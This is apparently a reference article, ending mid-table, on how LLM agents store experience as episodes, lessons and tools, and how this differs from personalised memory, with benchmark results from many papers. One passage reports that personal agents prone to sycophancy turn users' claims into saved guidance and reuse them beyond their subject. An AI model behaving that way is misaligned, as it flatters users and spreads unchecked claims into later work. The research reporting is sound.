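# Self-improving memory for LLM agents: how experience becomes lessons, tips and tools, and how this differs from personalised memory

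## How an LLM agent stores and reuses experience

Self-improving memory lets an AI agent get better at its tasks without changing its underlying model. The agent stores text or code drawn from its earlier attempts, and when a new task begins, it gives the model the relevant parts along with the task. Entries range from complete transcripts of past work to one-line tips and working programs.

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. An LLM agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a search query or a line of code. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next instruction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines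 agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent's actions can include calling a database or calculator, writing out a plan, editing a software project and sending messages to other agents (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*).

### Why each session starts from nothing

Running a model does not change its weights, so one session leaves no trace in the model for the next. A long chat seems continuous only because the software around the model resends the whole conversation at every turn. A new session starts with an empty transcript, and the model has only what it learned in training. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this statelessness and links it to agents repeating the same reasoning errors. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase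 for a week of sessions. Every Monday it works out the directory layout again, rereads the same introductory file, and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

An agent that has worked for months has far more old transcripts than it can usefully reread in a new session, so it needs some way to select from them. The context window, the amount of text a model can read at one time, is limited, and performance declines well before the limit. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the way models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the window grows. Part of the cause is architectural. A typical language model relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and a window of 10,000 tokens already holds a hundred million of them. Training data also contains fewer long texts than short ones. The decline is gradual,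 and models remain capable at long lengths.

### One attempt at a task

A trajectory, or episode, is the record of an agent's attempt at a task. It includes what the agent observed, what it did, the results of its actions, and how the attempt ended. It can be written as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action taken there. A trajectory often has a score $R(\tau)$, which may be as simple as right or wrong.

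Suppose a user asks her agent for the total she has paid her flatmates this year. The agent has access to her payments app, which returns 20 transactions a page, and there are 63 for the year. The agent requests only the first page, adds up the payments to the flatmates and reports a total. The user replies that the answer is wrong. The agent then requests all four pages, adds up the payments again and gets the right total.

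The example shows why Hu and colleagues separate the state of the environment from the agent's observation of it. The agent had observed 20 of the 63 transactions in the state. Nothing on the first page looked like an error, and without the user's reply the transcript would have recorded a confident wrong answer as a completed task.

### What counts as memory

Agent memory is information that an agent keeps outside the model's weights and can use in later sessions. *The components of agent memory* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar definition. Anthropic defines memory as knowledge that Claude has gained from experience, including its interactions with users and the tasks they assign, and that persists between sessions, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This definition excludes three other things that people might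 call learning.

One way to store experience is in the model's weights. A developer could collect thousands of transcripts like the payments case and train a model on them until it routinely reads every page.

Learning within a single conversation does not count either. When the agent corrected itself after the user's complaint, it was acting on the complaint in the transcript. It needed no stored memory to do this, and what it learned is lost when the session ends.

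The last exclusion is compaction, which lets an agent continue the same piece of work when a long conversation nears the limit of the context window. The software has the model summarise the conversation, then continues in a new window that starts from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output, and the new window also includes the five files the agent opened most recently. The distinction between compaction and memory is somewhat blurred, because an agent can also write notes to a file during a long job and read them after its window is reset. Such a file becomes memory in the sense used here once a later session can open it.

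Hu and colleagues define agent memory more broadly, including both information that training has put into the weights and information that an agent gathers and uses within a single task. The narrower definition makes it easier to test whether memory helps, because a researcher can erase an external store and run the same model again on the same tasks. Since the weights are unchanged, any difference in results must come from the store or from chance.

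Memory in this sense also resembles retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input. The two often use the same techniques. In classical RAG, however, somebody else wrote the documents and they do not change with use, whereas an agent builds its memory from its own actions and their results. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two have been converging and that some systems described as RAG refine stored skills over time.

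### The loop in symbols

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MemEvolve*, write the agent's choice of action as a function of four inputs. For a single agent it reads:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t, H_t, Q, c_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, meaning the language model and its fixed instructions, and $s_t$ is the part of the current state the agent can observe, such as the page of transactions on the screen. $H_t$ is the history of the present session, and $Q$ is the task. $c_t$ is the text or code the system has retrieved from memory for this step, and it may be empty.

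The whole memory, $M_t$, persists across sessions, whereas $H_t$ covers only the current one. Suppose that a week later the user asks, in a new session, how much rent she has paid since January. $H_t$ is now empty, and $\pi$ is the same function as before, with the same weights and the same tendency to stop at page one. The state is again a first page of 20 transactions that looks complete. Unless the agent is lucky, it can do better this time only because of something in $c_t$. (Earlier sessions can also change the environment, as when an agent repairs a program that it later uses, and those changes reach the agent through $s_t$.) A large, accurate store therefore has no effect if the right entry is not in $c_t$ when the agent decides what to do.

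### Encode, store, retrieve, manage

Zhang and colleagues compared twelve published memory systems by rebuilding them from a common set of parts. Their scheme splits any memory system into four operations.

Encoding turns raw experience into an entry worth keeping. The input, $\epsilon_t$, may be a single step, a stretch of a trajectory, the whole of it, the output of a tool, or a criticism the model has written of its own work. The output is an entry, $e_t = \mathcal{E}(\epsilon_t)$. Some systems do little more than shorten the transcript, while others have a language model work out a general lesson from it. The payments episode could yield any of these:

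- A fact about the user: her flatmates are Ana and Joe.
- The whole episode: every request, page and reply in order, including the wrong total.
- A lesson: this app returns transactions 20 at a time, so a total from one page may be incomplete without any warning.
- A tip: before adding up transactions, keep requesting pages until one has fewer than 20 entries.
- A function: a short program, `all_transactions(year)`, that fetches every page and returns the full list.

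Storing adds a new entry to the existing memory, $M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, e_t)$. Six of the twelve systems use only a vector database, which saves each entry with a list of numbers representing its meaning so that software can later find entries similar in meaning to a query. Others use structured text files, a graph of linked items or a library of tools. Storage can also be very simple. In one Anthropic experiment described by 机器之心, Claude received each question in a new session, with only a directory of notes carried over from earlier sessions.

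Retrieval takes the memory, the current state and the task, and returns the content that goes into the context window: $c_t = \mathcal{R}(M_t, s_t, Q)$. Its timing matters as well as its accuracy. Eight of the twelve systems supply memory once for the whole attempt, and four supply it step by step. In the rent case, a search at the outset could use only the word "rent" and the user's question, and might miss a tip about page lengths. A search just after the first 20 transactions arrive could use them as a better clue. However, supplying memory this way requires a search at every step, and most of these searches will find nothing useful.

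Managing takes the memory and returns a revised version, $M'_t = \mathcal{G}(M_t)$, without a new task. Ten sessions with the payments app might leave ten tips that differ only in wording, and this operation would merge them into one. It can also generalise or delete entries, and it usually runs between tasks. In one variety, called "dreaming", the agent reviews its notes alongside the old transcripts. Seven of the twelve systems have no managing step, and the five that do all date from April 2025 or later.

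Other authors divide the same cycle differently. Du divides it into writing, managing and reading, while Hu and colleagues divide it into formation, evolution and retrieval, with evolution covering both filing new entries and revising old ones. Du adds that the operations affect one another. What the agent retrieves affects what it does, and what it does becomes the experience from which it encodes the next entry. One bad entry can therefore affect many later steps.

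### From transcripts to tools

Histories of these systems usually trace changes in what they store. According to *MemEvolve*, early designs stored raw trajectories and showed them to the model as worked examples. Later designs instead stored more abstract text, such as lessons, tips and reasoning templates. More recent ones store callable tools and whole code repositories.

Luo and colleagues describe a similar progression in three stages and explain what drove the changes. In the storage stage, systems kept trajectories mostly unchanged, including the model's false statements and failed attempts. In the reflection stage, the system evaluated each trajectory and kept a critique or correction. These corrections were cleaner, but they remained scattered and tied to the circumstances of one episode. In the experience stage, the system compares many similar trajectories and extracts rules that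 hold across them. The rules should also be far shorter than the transcripts they came from, which matters because every retrieved word takes up room in the context window. For example, the payments transcript includes all 63 transactions, 20 of them twice, while the tip is one sentence.

The stages only roughly match the order in which the systems appeared. Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, appeared in May 2023, near the beginning of the sequence. By Du's account, it already stored each verified routine as runnable JavaScript, with a plain-language description for retrieving it. *MemEvolve* classes Voyager's entries as trajectories and tips, so sources differ even on how to classify the same system. ExpeL, from August 2023, kept lessons alongside its trajectories, while DiLu, six months later, kept only trajectories. SkillWeaver was saving experience as callable programs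 by April 2025, yet EvolveR, the latest of the twelve systems, from October 2025, stores tips and workflows in a text file. Luo and colleagues themselves say that the stages do not fully replace one another, and that a system in a later stage may keep features of an earlier one.

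## Two purposes of memory: knowing the user and getting better at tasks

The payments episode could yield both kinds of memory. The flatmates' names matter only to the woman who lives with them, but the tip about reading every page would help anyone whose agent uses the same app. *MemEvolve* divides agent memory "by objective" on this basis. Personalised memory records a user's details and preferences so that a chatbot can suit that person, while self-improving memory is meant to make the agent better at tasks.

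*MemEvolve* cites two earlier surveys for the division, but one of them, by Hu and colleagues, divides memory into three classes with different boundaries. Factual memory holds what the agent knows about past events, user preferences and the state of the outside world. Experiential memory holds what the agent has learned about how to act from its own successes and failures. Working memory is a scratchpad that lasts only as long as the current task, so it is not agent memory in the narrow sense used here.

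### Where the two schemes part

Factual memory can serve either purpose, so the split between factual and experiential memory does not match the split between personalised and self-improving memory. Hu and colleagues divide factual memory into facts about the user and facts about everything else, such as the state of a document or the abilities of another agent. *Mem-T* (2026) presents a memory system that records both kinds. Its instructions for recording facts give two examples: that the user prefers Python for backend tasks, and that version 2 of an API (an interface through which one program calls another) is deprecated, meaning due for withdrawal. The fact about the API concerns no user in particular, but a coding agent that remembers it will do its task better because it will stop writing calls that are about to break.

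Procedures can be personal. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) uses the same three class names as Hu and colleagues, but describes experiential memory as "learned from how the user works". A memory's class in Hu and colleagues' scheme therefore does not determine its class in *MemEvolve*'s. The grid below uses the payments example, with Hu and colleagues' classes as rows and *MemEvolve*'s as columns.

| | Serves one user | Serves anyone with the same task |
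|---|---|---|
| Fact | Her flatmates are Ana and Joe. | The app returns 20 transactions a page. |
| Procedure | When she asks what she has paid her flatmates, leave out birthday presents. | Before adding up transactions, request pages until one has fewer than 20. |

Other papers use one axis or the other. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) sorts systems by row, into those that keep facts about a user or environment and those that keep procedures. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) comes closer to the columns, separating personal memory, which stores the user's inputs and past conversations, from system memory, which stores reasoning steps and the by-products of carrying out tasks. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) lists personalisation and self-improvement as separate goals, but puts a programmer's workflow habits under personalisation.

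Papers classify memory systems in different ways, so the same system can fall into different categories. *MemEvolve* classifies MemGPT, a 2023 design in which the model moves text between its context window and outside storage, as an early self-improving system, while *Grounding Agent Memory* classifies it as a factual one. Hu and colleagues mention it as a way for a conversational agent to track user preferences and accumulate experience.

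Some evidence also suggests that facts belong in self-improving memory. In *From Memory to Skills*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent with a separate layer for facts about its environment, such as whether a machine runs Debian or macOS, which determines the right command for installing software. When they removed the layer, the agent's success rate fell slightly in all five kinds of task they tried, by between 2.6 and 5.2 percentage points.

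### A personalised memory, step by step

Mem0 is a widely used personalised memory system. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) explain it with a dinner recommendation. A user says she is vegetarian and avoids dairy. When she asks in a later session what to have for dinner, an assistant without memory suggests chicken. The original version of Mem0 avoids this mistake in four steps.

1. **Extract.** After each exchange, a language model receives the two new messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the whole conversation. It returns a short list of facts worth keeping, such as "is vegetarian" and "avoids dairy".
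2. **Update.** For each new fact, software finds the ten stored memories closest to it in meaning. The model compares them and picks one of four operations: add the fact, merge it into an existing memory, delete a memory that it contradicts, or do nothing.
3. **Retrieve.** When the user asks about dinner, software searches the store for memories close in meaning to the question and puts them in the context window.
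4. **Answer.** The model replies with the question and the retrieved memories in front of it.

The delete operation has drawn the most criticism. If a user starts eating fish and the system deletes "is vegetarian", it loses the fact that she used to be one, which would explain why her old shopping lists contain no fish. In *TSUBASA*, Zhang and Wang replace deletion with an operation called RECONCILE, which records in one entry that the user previously preferred X but, as of a given date, prefers Y. Their system also turns words like "yesterday" into calendar dates so that the entries still make sense later.

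Mem0 has since stopped overwriting memories too. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a version that only adds them. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in the store, so the system can link "your old neighborhood" to New York. The new version also records what the agent said, such as that it had booked a flight for 3 March. The old version often ignored such statements and kept only what the user said.

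Dates cause a further problem because people talk about events before or after they happen. On 28 May, a user may mention a trip that begins on 29 May. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents Temporal Semantic Memory, a system that files each fact under the date of the event rather than the date of the chat. It then groups related facts within each month, and a model summarises each group along with the traits and preferences the user showed in those conversations. To answer a question, the system identifies the period it concerns, drops summaries from other periods, and ranks chat messages higher if their facts fall within that period.

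Su and colleagues tested this on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. Temporal Semantic Memory answered 74.8% correctly, against 56.8% when the answering model received the full history. On questions that required reasoning about time, the figures were 69.9% and 31.6%. It did less well on the 30 questions about the user's preferences, where it got 12 right and Mem0 got 18. With a different answering model it got 20 right, one fewer than a plain search over the chat history. Thirty questions are too few to rank the systems, but they come closest to testing what people mean by personalisation, and they did not produce the large overall gain.

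### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval test

Most published results for personalised memory come from two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo consists of ten long conversations, each between two people who talk about their daily lives over many sessions. Chhikara and colleagues count about 26,000 tokens and 200 questions per conversation. Some questions require one fact from the history, while others require combining several facts, working out when things happened, or giving an open-ended answer. Another category tests whether a system reports that the conversation doesn't contain the answer. Chhikara and colleagues left this category out because it lacked reference answers.

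LongMemEval is closer to ordinary use because its histories are chats between a user and an assistant. Each question depends on information hidden in one or more of these chats. The questions test five abilities: extracting a fact, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about time, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the history does not contain the answer. The histories run from 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens.

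Scoring answers by the words they share with the correct answer can give a wrong answer a high score. If the correct answer is "Alice was born in March" and a system answers "Alice was born in July", nearly all the words match. Chhikara and colleagues therefore used a second language model to judge the answers. By that measure, Mem0 scored 26% higher, in relative terms, than OpenAI's memory feature on LoCoMo. It also used over 90% fewer tokens than putting the whole conversation into the context window.

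Scores on both tests have since risen steeply. Mem0 reports 92.5 on LoCoMo for its 2026 version, up from 71.4, and 94.4 on LongMemEval, up from 67.8. However, comparing scores from different reports is risky. Su and colleagues measured Mem0 at 53.6% on LongMemEval, 14 points below the company's figure for its old version. The company ran its managed platform, which has optimisations missing from the open-source release, and the set-ups may have differed in other ways. Mem0 warns that a larger context window, a stronger model or more aggressive searching can raise scores on these two tests even if the memory is no better.

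The company puts more weight on BEAM, a benchmark with histories of up to 10 million tokens, too long to fit in the model's context window. Its system scored 90.4 there on following the user's preferences, but only 20.2 on putting events in order and 16.3 on reasoning about time. This is roughly what one would expect, since the system needs to find only one relevant entry to follow a preference but has to find every event to put them in order.

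None of these tests requires an agent to carry out a task. Tang and colleagues treat LoCoMo as a test of consistent memory, not skill, and ran several systems on both LoCoMo and a set of working tasks. One system, EverOS, scored 51.0 on LoCoMo, about twice the 24.4 of an agent without memory. But it solved only 26.9% of software engineering tasks, compared with 38.5% for the agent without memory. The software engineering scores are all multiples of 1/26, so the gap may be only three tasks, and EverOS beat the agent without memory at mathematics and information retrieval. Even so, the software engineering result is a reason not to treat a high recall score as evidence of better work.

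Recall tests for the self-improving kind of memory have begun to appear. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, replaced the chats with records of agents at work on websites, including an online shop and an office service desk. The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know:

- where things are on a page
- how the site changes after an action
- the steps of common jobs
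- recurring traps, which the benchmark calls "gotchas"
- assumptions that hold on other sites but fail on this one

Without the records, the best of the leading models that Wu and colleagues tested answered 14.1% of the questions correctly, so general knowledge alone is not enough for most of them. Their best memory system, which stored the records as files and had a coding agent search them, reached 72.5%. Questions about traps were by far the hardest. In a separate trial, a coding agent that already had the right files correctly answered 98.6% of questions about page contents but only 51.7% of those about traps. Many of the benchmark's questions can be answered only from failed attempts, so a memory that keeps only successes would lack the answers.

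### The two objectives as formulas

The formulas here are this reference's own, in the notation of the agent loop. Let $\tau(Q, M)$ be the trajectory an agent produces on task $Q$ with store $M$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over tasks. For a single user $u$, personalised memory aims to make this large:

$$J_u(M^u) = \mathbb{E}_{Q \sim D_u}\left[F_u(\tau(Q, M^u))\right]$$

$D_u$ is the range of requests that this user will make, $M^u$ is the store the system keeps for her, and $F_u$ measures how well the agent's conduct suits her. Self-improving memory aims to make this large:

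$$J(M) = \mathbb{E}_{Q \sim D}\left[R(\tau(Q, M))\right]$$

Here $D$ is the range of future tasks, whoever sets them, and $R$ is the trajectory's score, or reward. A single store $M$ may serve every user.

The formulas differ in who judges and in whose tasks count, though the first difference is less firm. Tang and colleagues, whose system is self-improving, let the reward reflect user satisfaction as well as task success. If $R$ includes the satisfaction of whoever set the task, then $F_u$ is just $R$ for one person, and the two objectives differ only in the range of tasks they cover.

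### How the two kinds compare

The two kinds of memory differ most in what makes an entry correct. If a user says that she now eats fish, her word is enough, and no tool can check such a preference against the environment. But if she says that the payments app returns 50 transactions a page, checking the app can show that she is wrong. *Grounding Agent Memory* therefore lets its system use read-only tools before saving an entry, to look at the environment, check the claim, try the procedure again and see whether an older rule still holds. Reflecting on a past transcript, however carefully, cannot answer these questions, because the agent may never have visited the relevant page and the environment may have changed since.

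When users do not state their preferences, a system has to infer them. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this with 459 histories of users who leave details out of their requests. An agent had to recall a preference, work one out from past choices, or carry one over to a new setting. Across five language models, existing memory systems often did no better than giving the model the whole history. The paper's own method records a guess at the preference, checks it against the user's behaviour and revises it. It was the only method to beat the full history at carrying a preference over. The procedure closely resembles drawing a lesson from several episodes, except that the lesson is about the user.

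The typical failure of personalised memory is to apply a preference where it is irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes to skim novels. Her agent must choose how thoroughly to validate data before merging a large product catalogue. With her reading habit in its context window, it may choose "quick" over "comprehensive". The researchers built 105 such scenarios, each pairing harmless details of someone's private life with a professional task, and measured the share of critical settings for which the agent chose a worse value than it did without memory. Across eight models, the share ranged from 38% to 83%. When the stored memories were equally irrelevant but expressed no such preference, it ranged from 5% to 12%.

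Those rates are a worst case. Dabas and colleagues revised each scenario over up to four attempts to provoke as much drift as possible. The memories also often shared words with the tool's settings at first. When they gave each scenario memories written for a different one, the effect shrank to 85% of its original size in one model and 41% in another.

Self-improving memory fails in a similar way when an agent applies a lesson from one episode to cases it does not fit, or keeps applying it after the software has changed. The table lists these and other differences.

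| | Personalised memory | Self-improving memory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | What the user says and chooses | Actions, their results, and feedback on the outcome |
| What makes an entry correct | It is true of this user, who is the authority on her own preferences | It holds in the environment, which the agent can often check |
| Success signal | The user is satisfied and need not repeat herself; in benchmarks, correct recall | More tasks completed, or the same tasks in fewer steps |
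| Who may share it | Normally only the user it describes | Potentially every user with similar tasks, once private details are out |
| How it goes stale | The user moves house, changes her mind or changes her habits | An app, website or codebase changes |
| Typical failure | A preference affects a task it has nothing to do with | A lesson reaches cases it does not fit |

The practical stakes are highest when deciding whether users should share a memory store. Zhang and Wang object on privacy grounds even to training a memory system on other users' data, and a shared store can leak private details directly. But if each user has a separate store, each user's agent has to learn about the 20-transaction pages for itself.

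### Three hard cases

A user's correction may be about her, the task, or both. In the payments episode, the user said the total was wrong, and the lesson was about the app, so it would help any user. If she had said that birthday presents to Joe do not count, the correction would have applied only to her. The two cases look much alike during the session, because in both the user objects and the agent changes its total.

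Agents that get this wrong can do lasting harm. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies personal agents that write their own guidance and are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says. Once an agent rewrites a user's claim as guidance, the claim becomes harder to control, and the agent reuses it even outside its original subject. Editing the saved note, or firmly instructing the agent not to save one, brought failures back to the level seen when the claim stayed within a single session. Much of the damage therefore comes from turning a user's claim into guidance.

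In other cases a preference decides how the agent should use its tools. Er, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *MemToolAgent*, point out that "create a ticket" may mean a Zendesk ticket to one user and a Jira issue to another. An agent that opens the wrong one fails at the task, and it can only avoid this by knowing which one the user means. Their system records personal and general experience in the same format: the request, the tools the agent called, whether the user accepted the result, and a short critique if the user did not. One critique that is not about personal preferences concerns an agent that was asked to draw a chart only if visits to a site had passed 21. The agent drew the chart even though the highest count was 19.

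The shared format worked for both purposes. On general office tasks, accuracy rose from 57.6% without memory to 85.1%, though the store always held at least one request built from the same template as the test request. On a test of personal tool choice, the system picked the right tool for 41 of 50 requests, while Mem0 and A-MEM, another memory system, each got 35. Er and colleagues ran each test once, so the six-request gap is suggestive, not conclusive. They had to treat the two purposes somewhat differently. For personal use, the model that writes the entries looks for patterns across similar past requests and records general preferences, and the search works best when it returns a longer list of past cases. This makes sense if it takes many choices to reveal a preference but only one good precedent to correct a mistake.

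Assistants built around their user can keep the two kinds of memory separate or mix them. *MemSlides* (2026) presents a slide-making assistant that separates them. Its record of the user's preferences determines what the slides should look like. Its tool memory holds errors and successful sequences of actions from earlier editing, which help the agent make changes without repeating its mistakes. If the preferences were deleted, the assistant would still edit competently, but not to the user's taste. *Agent Zero Memory* does not separate the two. It learns from how the user works, saves the useful parts when a task ends, and makes one agent's lessons available to every agent in the organisation, so one employee's habit could become a rule for all employees.

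### Content, use or degree

An entry's content is a poor guide to which kind of memory it belongs to. "Prefers Python for backend tasks" describes a person, but if that person runs the project and all its code is in Python, it is also an instruction for every agent on the project. Asking whether an entry helps with a task doesn't settle the question either, because personal facts can help too. The entry naming the user's flatmates, Ana and Joe, is the most personal in the store, but the agent needs it to work out how much the user paid them.

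A better test is whether a memory still helps when only the user or only the task changes. The tip about pages still helps when a different user asks for a total, but not when the same user asks about dinner. Her diet helps with the dinner question but not with the other user's total. By this test, personalised memory holds what stays useful across one person's tasks, and self-improving memory holds what stays useful across different people.

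Usefulness in this sense is a matter of degree, because an entry may help one person, everyone, or a group of any size in between. A company's engineers may all want Jira while its support staff all want Zendesk. "Create tickets in Jira" is then a preference the engineers share, or a fact about how their department works. In the formulas, the group's tasks would replace $D_u$. A system with just two stores will misplace this entry unless the entry itself records whom and what it applies to. Current systems often lose that information. Dabas and colleagues found that three widely used memory frameworks frequently dropped the personal context of a remark when they stored it, so that the agent later received a comment about someone's private life as a general instruction.

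## Keeping whole past episodes

The simplest self-improving memory keeps each trajectory whole and shows it to the model again when a similar task comes up. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. Developers often write such examples by hand, but they can also come from an agent's own past work.

### Save, search and show

Sarukkai and Zhang, in *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents*, describe a loop of four steps. With the payments app it would run like this:

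1. The agent attempts the task, and the software records every request, page and reply.
2. A verifier checks the result. This could be a test program, a signal from the environment, or a user who says that the total is wrong.
3. If the attempt passes, the software stores the trajectory in a vector database.
4. When the user later asks about her rent, the software finds the stored trajectories closest in meaning to her request and copies them into the context window as worked examples.

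Systems differ in which episodes they keep. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) keeps only successes. A model can imitate a successful attempt from start to finish, but to learn from a failed one it must first work out which steps were good and which caused the failure. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) keeps failures too and tells the model which episodes succeeded. Successful episodes can still contain mistakes. The payments episode would be kept because it ended with the right total, even though it includes a wrong total in the middle.

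They also differ in how much they show the agent. Ferraz and colleagues put one, two or four whole trajectories at the start of the model's input. Sarukkai and colleagues have their agent search again before every decision and show it segments from the six or ten trajectories that best match its current situation.

### What five episodes cost

Suppose a payments episode takes 8,000 tokens, mostly transaction records, and a one-sentence lesson takes 25. Five episodes then fill 40,000 tokens of the context window, while five lessons fill 125. The software resends the window at every step, so over a ten-step attempt the model receives 400,000 tokens of episodes, or 1,250 tokens if it is given lessons instead.

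Caching can avoid most of the repeated processing if the examples stay the same throughout the attempt. If the agent fetches new examples at every step, the model has to process its input afresh each time. Writing lessons also takes processing, since a model must read all five episodes, but it does so only once.

### Growing and pruning a store of successes

Sarukkai and colleagues tested their method on three benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text-only simulation of household chores. In InterCode-SQL, the agent writes database queries to answer a user's question, and in Wordcraft it combines elements to make new ones. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It started with 4 to 18 human-written examples, worked through a set of training tasks, and added every successful attempt to its store. The researchers then tested it on new tasks.

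The results of this procedure varied a good deal from run to run. An early success influences later attempts, which then become examples themselves, so small differences at the start can grow. The researchers therefore tried two ways of improving the store.

One was to drop the worst databases. Five agents built separate databases in parallel. After 10 tasks, then 20, 40 and so on, the software compared the agents' success rates since the last check and replaced the worst database with a copy of the best.

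The other was to keep the individual episodes that had most helped later tasks. Each episode $\tau$ received a score:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the agent retrieved the episode during that task. An episode retrieved three times in a successful task and once in a failed task scores 3/4. For each training task, the software kept only the highest-scoring successful episode from the five databases. The score measures association, so an episode can get credit for a success that was due to other examples retrieved with it.

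| Success rate on new tasks (%) | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Every success added | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Worst databases dropped | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| Most helpful episodes kept | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Both refinements | 93 | 82 | 69 |

These figures are averages over five runs. Sarukkai and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 poster gives three of them as one point lower. On ALFWorld, most of the gain came from adding successful episodes. Using both refinements added four more points, which is not much larger than the variation between runs. On Wordcraft, keeping the most helpful episodes made a clearer difference. Both refinements need five times as many model calls during training, but no more at test time.

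Most of the improvement came within the first quarter of the training tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent reached a success rate of 84% after 100 tasks and 89% after 3,500. As the store grows, the agent retrieves each new example less often. Some added examples lowered the success rate, probably because a successful attempt can include a bad decision that the agent later copies.

For comparison, the agent with only human-written examples solved 87% of ALFWorld tasks in at least one of two attempts, and 92% in at least one of three. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o, again with only human-written examples, gave 88%. In this case, a store of past successes helped about as much as a better model.

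Models newer than GPT-4o-mini have also gained from stored trajectories. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on household, shopping and science tasks. Showing the models trajectories from their own earlier attempts raised success rates in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The average rose from 40.6% for a plain agent to 53.5%.

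### When the right episodes are missing

Ferraz and colleagues studied what happens when the stored episodes are less suitable. Their method, ExpRAG, retrieves whole trajectories either once at the start or at every step. In the main experiments, the trajectories came from scripted experts built into the test environments. The results therefore show how well an agent can use good examples, but give less evidence about whether it can produce them.

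With no change to its weights, the small model Ministral 3-8B scored 4.5% on ALFWorld without memory, 39.3% with one past episode, 51.0% with two and 64.2% with four. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, it scored 10.4% without memory, then 26.6%, 34.7% and 33.6% with one, two and four episodes. Using four episodes instead of one quadrupled the text, and the score kept rising on ALFWorld but stopped rising after two episodes on ScienceWorld.

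The choice of episodes mattered more than their number. Without memory, the model solved none of the hard types of ALFWorld task. Four episodes from the full store raised its success rate on these tasks to 65.0%, while four from a store of easy types raised it to only 7.1%.

Searching for examples again at every step helped on easy ALFWorld tasks but lowered the score on hard ones from 65.0% to 55.7%. Ferraz and colleagues suggest the changing examples may be the cause. The agent's earlier actions stay in its context window, but the examples that led to them disappear.

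They also trained models to use retrieved episodes, which goes beyond memory in the narrow sense because it changes the weights. They trained Ministral on easy tasks and tested it on hard ones. On ALFWorld, Ministral scored 34.4% after ordinary training, or 67.2% if it saw relevant episodes at test time. It scored 88.5% when trained with retrieved episodes in the input. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 15.6%, 28.1% and 42.2%. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, though Gemma 3-4B gained nothing on ScienceWorld.

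The model trained this way performed well when the store held only five expert episodes for each hard task type. It could also use episodes from a larger language model, which took less direct routes than the experts. It still outperformed the ordinarily trained model on ALFWorld when the store held only episodes from easy tasks, but not when the store was empty.

In the test closest to self-improvement, the model received a record of its own first attempts and tried the same tasks again. All 61 first attempts on ALFWorld had failed, as had 62 of the 64 on ScienceWorld. The second attempts were substantially better than the first on ALFWorld and worse on ScienceWorld. Because the tasks were the same, the ALFWorld result shows only that the model could correct a failure, not that it could use the experience on a new task.

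### Why episodes help, and how they mislead

An episode keeps details that nobody knew would matter. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, checked whether each memory system still held the answers to 60 questions about agents' past trajectories anywhere in its storage. HippoRAG, which turns text into a graph of facts, held 10% of the answers. SimpleMem, which writes short notes, held 35%, and PlugMem, which keeps the raw record alongside its summaries, held 98%. One question asked how many times the agent had scrolled before leaving a product page, a detail that a summary would be unlikely to include.

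Keeping the episode also lets the model wait until it knows the new task before it generalises. From the payments episode, an agent could learn about page lengths, the format of a request to the app, or how to recognise a flatmate's payment. A lesson written in advance can cover only one or two of these.

Wang and colleagues built a system around this idea that stores only trajectories and their outcomes. Before each task, it either shows the agent some past trajectories unchanged or has a model turn them into a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a warning based on past failures. It discards this guidance after the task. Average success was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% when the agent always saw the trajectories themselves. Storing the guidance for reuse did worse in every setting where they tried it.

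Agents' readiness to follow examples also leads them to copy old mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, correct or not. They compared a fixed store of correct examples with three growing stores: one that kept everything, one filtered by a language model, and one filtered by checking outputs against the correct answers.

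| Success rate (%) | Medical-records agent | Driving agent |
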